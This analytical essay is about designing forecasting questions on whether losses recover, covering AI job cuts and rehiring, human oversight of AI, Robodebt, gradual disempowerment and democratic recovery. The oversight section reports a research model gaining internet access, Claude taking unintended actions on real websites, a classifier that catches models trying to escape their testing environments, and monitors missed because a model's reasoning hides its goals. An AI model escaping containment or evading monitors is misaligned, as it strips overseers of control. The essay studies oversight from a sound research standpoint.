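SHL's figure can't be an accurate estimate of how many people this has happened to. About 160 million Americans have jobs, and 19% of them is 30 million. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted nearly 55,000 US job cuts attributed to AI in 2025, out of roughly 1.2 million announced cuts in total. Challenger surely missed many cuts that employers made quietly or explained in other ways, but the true number isn't 500 times higher. Some respondents probably used a looser definition of being replaced. The survey also included only people with jobs, which leaves out anyone who lost one to AI and never found another.

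The Careerminds and Visier results may be compatible, because an employer can refill a role with somebody other than the worker it laid off. The average employer in the Careerminds survey refilled at least about 26% of roles, taking the lowest share in each employer's band and counting employers without a band as zero. Visier found that about one laid-off worker in twenty went back. The comparison is loose, because Visier's data include every kind of layoff and are older than the survey. Telephone operators lost out in a related way. Their old work never returned, and younger women took up the other kinds of work that grew, while the former operators did worse.

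Forecasts of rehiring are no more consistent. Gartner, a research company, expects that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30% of the employees they laid off because of AI, probably at a higher cost. Stan (2026) reports in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* that Forrester, a competitor of Gartner, expects half of AI layoffs to reverse, with the work going offshore or to people on lower wages. In SHL's survey, 51% of workers asked back wanted a substantial pay rise and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security. If Forrester is right about pay, a count of jobs would show a recovery that the workers would dispute.

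A rehire may also not last. Managers told Robert Half that they had restored jobs mainly because AI needed more human supervision than expected and could not replace experienced staff's knowledge of the organisation. Both are limits of the systems that employers had at the time. A company that rehired in 2026 because its software was not good enough has reason to try again with a better version. If it then cut the job again, a survey that had counted the job as restored would be out of date.

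## Human oversight that weakens and is restored

Nobody publishes a figure for human oversight of AI comparable to the monthly unemployment rate, so anyone who writes a forecasting question about oversight has to choose an indicator before setting a level. A deeper problem is that people who lose oversight may also lose the means of getting it back, which would make recoveries rarer than they are for jobs.

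### What a question could measure

Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide who gets a loan. The table gives invented levels for three indicators of human oversight at the bank.

| Indicator | Crossing | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loan refusals that a person reviews before they take effect | Falls below 50% | At least 60% for twelve months |
| Time from a warning to a complete halt, measured in drills | Rises above one hour | One hour or less in four quarterly drills in a row |
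| Share of normal work that staff can do with the system switched off for two days | Falls below 40% | At least 40% in two yearly exercises in a row |

The share of refusals reviewed is the easiest indicator to count and to satisfy without real oversight. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day can spend nearly five minutes on each of 1,000 refusals. If the system starts producing 20,000 refusals a day and the same ten people still approve every one, they have about 14 seconds for each. The indicator would stay at 100% while the reviews became almost worthless. The bank could test for this by adding refusals with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

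OpenAI adopted rules in August 2026 on how quickly it must halt AI training runs and evaluations. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI reported that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure covers only carrying out the order, so it isn't comparable with the hour allowed for raising the alarm and deciding what to do.

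Both measurements start after a person or system notices a problem. If a model misbehaves for two weeks before a monitor detects it, the halting time could still be 35 seconds. Fortune notes that a model's written-out reasoning does not always accurately reflect its goals, so monitors that rely on it could miss problems.

Some halts involve no human decision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts by a model to escape its testing environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Whoever writes a question would have to say whether such an automatic stop counts as human oversight. It reasonably could, as long as people set the rule and can inspect and change it.

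The remaining indicator, how much work staff can do without the system, measures whether people can shut it down in practice. A bank that can turn off its AI in seconds will still hesitate if it can't process any loans without it. This indicator may also give the earliest warning that a loss of oversight is becoming hard to reverse.

### Lapses that ended within weeks

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

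On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The company considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In both cases, a company's control over a model lapsed, and the company then adopted stricter rules than it had before. On a chart, oversight would dip briefly and then rise above its earlier level.

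But neither event shows what happens when oversight erodes gradually. Staff could identify particular actions that should not have happened, and the managers who ordered the restrictions still had the authority and knowledge to do so. An eleven-day pause delays an AI company's work and costs it money, but the company can still function. If oversight eroded gradually, a company would give up one check at a time, each for a sensible reason, until it depended on systems that nobody there could supervise, and there might be no incident to investigate. The public also knows about these two lapses mainly because the companies noticed and disclosed them.

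A quick recovery can be followed by a relapse. On 18 August, OpenAI had announced an earlier two-week pause and new security procedures after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The next pause began 33 days later. The two incidents may have had different causes, but a forecasting question that counted thirty days without another pause as a recovery could have resolved that way just before the second pause.

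### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed human checks for years. It applied fixed arithmetic to tax records rather than using modern AI, but its decisions mattered a great deal to people on low incomes. The government eventually reversed it.

Australians on many benefits have to report their earnings every fortnight. When tax records didn't match what someone had reported, staff used to look into the case and could ask employers for payslips. The government piloted an online system, known as Robodebt, in 2015 and put it into full use in September 2016. If people did not supply their own records, the system spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average. The department went from starting about 20,000 reviews a year to starting about 20,000 a week.

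A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, and correctly claim benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. The system would spread her earnings evenly over the year, as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. She would appear to have hidden income while on benefits, and the government would demand money back.

Officials had several chances to stop the scheme. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found in July 2023 that officials had also misled the Ombudsman, the watchdog that investigated the scheme in 2017.

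The government backed down only when it faced defeat in the Federal Court. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone. Deanna Amato had sued with the help of legal aid lawyers, and eight days after the announcement the government conceded in court that the debt it had claimed from her was unlawful.

A suitable indicator would have been the share of these debts that an official checked against evidence of fortnightly earnings before demanding payment. It would have collapsed in September 2016 and recovered about 38 months later, when the government gave in, assuming that staff properly checked the debts they raised after that. A question with a three-year deadline would have resolved as crossed and not recovered, two months before the recovery. A five-year deadline would have left time for the share to recover and for a full year of proper checking.

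Repaying the money took longer. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class action settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In May 2020 the government had promised to refund A$721 million. The settlement added A$112 million, which averaged less than A$300 per person before legal costs. Lawyers later challenged that settlement with evidence from the royal commission, and in September 2025, almost six years after abandoning the method, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

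Repayment could not undo all the harm. The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and reported that it made many people feel like criminals. The commission heard from the families of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt demands, and was confident there had been other such deaths. An indicator can recover even though some of the people affected do not, as happened with the telephone operators whose jobs AT&T automated.

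### Whether people could still correct the loss

Robodebt ended because people outside the department could still challenge it. Amato did not need the department's permission to sue, and her lawyers and the Federal Court didn't depend on the software. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people like these lose their influence too.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to seize it. Companies and governments would give more work to AI because it was cheaper or better. States would have less reason to represent their citizens as they came to need less of their labour. AI would also give states more influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for people to organise against the change. Each loss would make the others harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect the result to be global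 and permanent, and they believe that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. They think that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough.

Warming of 1.7°C may make countries poorer and damage the forests they rely on to absorb carbon, but it doesn't take away people's ability to cut emissions. A loss of oversight might instead speed itself up, as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet does.

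To see how this would affect a forecast, suppose that oversight has fallen below its level and has a 30% chance of recovering in each year it stays there. The chance of recovery is then 83% within five years and 97% within ten. If the yearly chance instead starts at 30% but halves every year, as the people who could restore oversight lose their skills and influence, the chance of recovery is 48% within five years and 49% within ten. In that case, oversight that has not recovered after three years has only about a 7% chance of ever recovering.

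If Kulveit and colleagues are right, extending the deadline would add very few recoveries. "Return pending" would also become misleading after a few years, even if nobody could prove that the loss was permanent.

### Why some people expect a correction

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, draws the opposite conclusion from the slow pace. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that people will understand the problem much better once it starts to develop and, with help from AI, will be able to respond more effectively than they could today. In the most extreme case, where everyone is losing power, everyone would have a strong incentive to fix the problem.

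Davidson also doubts that the people at the top would lose control if AI systems did what their owners wanted. People would still own the capital that earned the income, and governments could tax any wages that went to AI. The dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

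This is less reassuring about public oversight than about human control in general. If a few dozen people can still stop an AI system but everyone else has lost any say, an indicator based on ordinary citizens' rights would remain below its level. Even those at the top may hold formal authority without real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend the money. English kings lost their power partly through civil war and revolution, though, so their example doesn't show that control can erode unnoticed.

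*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also gives Davidson's best case for the other side, which he found more convincing than he expected. In this scenario, people gradually come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. They would have plenty of time to respond but little desire to. His argument that slow problems are easier to correct therefore depends on people continuing to want accurate information.

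In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance to AI. He points out that the feedback loops in their scenario only make matters worse. He expects some people to organise against AI, as American screenwriters did in 2023 when they went on strike and demanded rules on its use. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than workers displaced by earlier technologies. He also expects the EU, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a loss of oversight in one place need not spread everywhere.

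But resistance doesn't always restore what people have lost. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. His discussion of lock-in, in which past spending and established routines make an early choice hard to reverse, supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument more than his own.

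Competition could make it hard for one organisation to restore oversight alone. If an insurer goes back to a day of human review for each claim while its rival's AI settles claims in seconds, the insurer may lose customers. A law requiring human review at both companies would remove this disadvantage, so recovery may depend on whether governments can still pass and enforce such laws.

### How often democracies recover

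No society has yet lost oversight of AI in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear, so there are no recoveries to study. Democratic decline is a closer comparison than temperature, because leaders who weaken democracy usually weaken the people who could stop them. These leaders typically attack the media and civil society first, according to V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that rates countries' political systems.

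*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) defines a democratic turnaround as a substantial decline in democracy that is closely followed by, and linked to, a substantial improvement. The turnaround is U-shaped if the country returns to roughly its earlier level, J-shaped if it ends up clearly more democratic than before, and L-shaped if clearly less so. A rule that required a return to the original level would exclude the L-shaped cases.

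In this early version of their study, 48% of declines between 1900 and 2022 turned around, and 93% of those turnarounds restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy. The 93% counts only declines that turned around, so the recovery rate for all declines was about 45%. Nord has since extended the count to 2023 and found that 102 of 198 declines, or 52%, had turned around.

Many of these countries were not democracies to begin with, so their declines did not cross the line from democracy to autocracy. A January 2025 V-Dem policy brief, based on the published study, gives separate figures for declines that began in democracies. Since 1994, 49 of these have had a known outcome. In 41 of them democracy broke down, meaning that the country became an autocracy. Democracy returned after 54% of the breakdowns, or about 22.

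Of these 49 declines, eight did not cross the line into autocracy, about 22 crossed and recovered, and about 19 crossed and did not recover. The recoveries make up about 45% of the total, close to the 42% recovery rate that V-Dem reports for declines in democracies over this period.

In countries that recovered, the democratic decline usually stopped and reversed early, on average within about five years of its start. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has broken down and returned to its earlier level after a decline lasting more than ten years. V-Dem concludes that reversal becomes "close to impossible" by then, because autocrats have consolidated their rule.

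This is what we would expect if the chance of recovery fell each year, as in the calculation above. It could also happen because countries with strong courts and a united opposition recover quickly, leaving mostly weaker countries among the long declines. The recovery rate would then fall over time even if no individual country's chances got worse. Both explanations probably play a part, but only the first supports Kulveit and colleagues.

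The factors that help countries recover are more encouraging for Davidson and Jedlička. V-Dem emphasises independent courts, fair elections, broad opposition coalitions and mass protest. Honest elections and independent election authorities played a role in almost half of the turnarounds between 2000 and 2023. As in Robodebt, people could reverse the loss because some institutions had kept their independence.

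### How long a recovery has to last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, accept that many democracies recover but argue that few of these recoveries last. They looked at countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, and counted a recovery as enduring only if the country kept its restored level of democracy for at least five years. Before 1994, 81.8% of recoveries endured. Of the 21 since then, only two did, a share they give as 10.5%.

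The exact percentages are uncertain. The 9.5% rate (two out of 21) includes five recoveries that finished in 2022, the last year of the data, which was too late to tell whether they would last. Leaving those out gives two out of 16, or 12.5%. Recoveries that finished in 2019 or 2020 could have failed the test by 2022 but could not yet have passed it. The true rate may therefore be somewhat higher, though probably still far below the rate before 1994.

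The test is also strict. A country fails if its score on V-Dem's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.05 within five years. A fall from 0.80 to 0.74 would count as a failure, even though 0.74 is still well above 0.5, the threshold Bianchi and colleagues use for democracy.

Both sides can be right about Zambia. V-Dem lists it as a recent recovery because the opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema defeated an increasingly authoritarian president in 2021. But according to Bianchi and colleagues, after some early reforms, Hichilema's government prevented opposition parties from organising and introduced intrusive laws on cybercrime.

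They give two reasons for such relapses that could also apply to oversight of AI. Officials and laws from the authoritarian period remain in place, and new leaders have little incentive to give up the powers they inherit. Similarly, a ministry that brought back human review might still have the old software, no budget for reviewers, and managers who liked the savings.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on the length of the return rule. The table applies Bianchi and colleagues' results to the 49 declines in V-Dem's data. It is only a rough guide because the two teams did not count exactly the same cases.

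| Time the restored level must last | Not crossed | Crossed and recovered | Crossed and not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 8 | About 22 | About 19 |
| Five years | 8 | About 3 | About 38 |
| Six years | 8 | 0 | 41 |

If a recovery counts no matter how briefly it lasts, the recovery rate is about 45%. If it must last at least five years, the rate is about 6%. With a six-year minimum, the rate is zero because the two countries that passed the five-year test, Mali and Malawi, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Someone who quotes a "chance of recovery" without saying how long the recovery must last could mean any of these rates.

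A five-year minimum would leave most questions about AI unresolved for too long. A one-year minimum with a deadline five years after the crossing would be more practical, and it would have counted Robodebt as recovered. It would measure whether people restored oversight, but give little evidence of whether they kept it.

The author could cover that by also asking, "If oversight recovers, will it fall below the level again within five years?" Forecasters could answer this follow-up from the start, and the main question could still resolve without waiting for its result. The follow-up should define a relapse by the original level, unlike the test Bianchi and colleagues use. If the bank's staff went from reviewing 95% of loan refusals to 88%, that would be worth investigating, but they would still be far above the 50% level.
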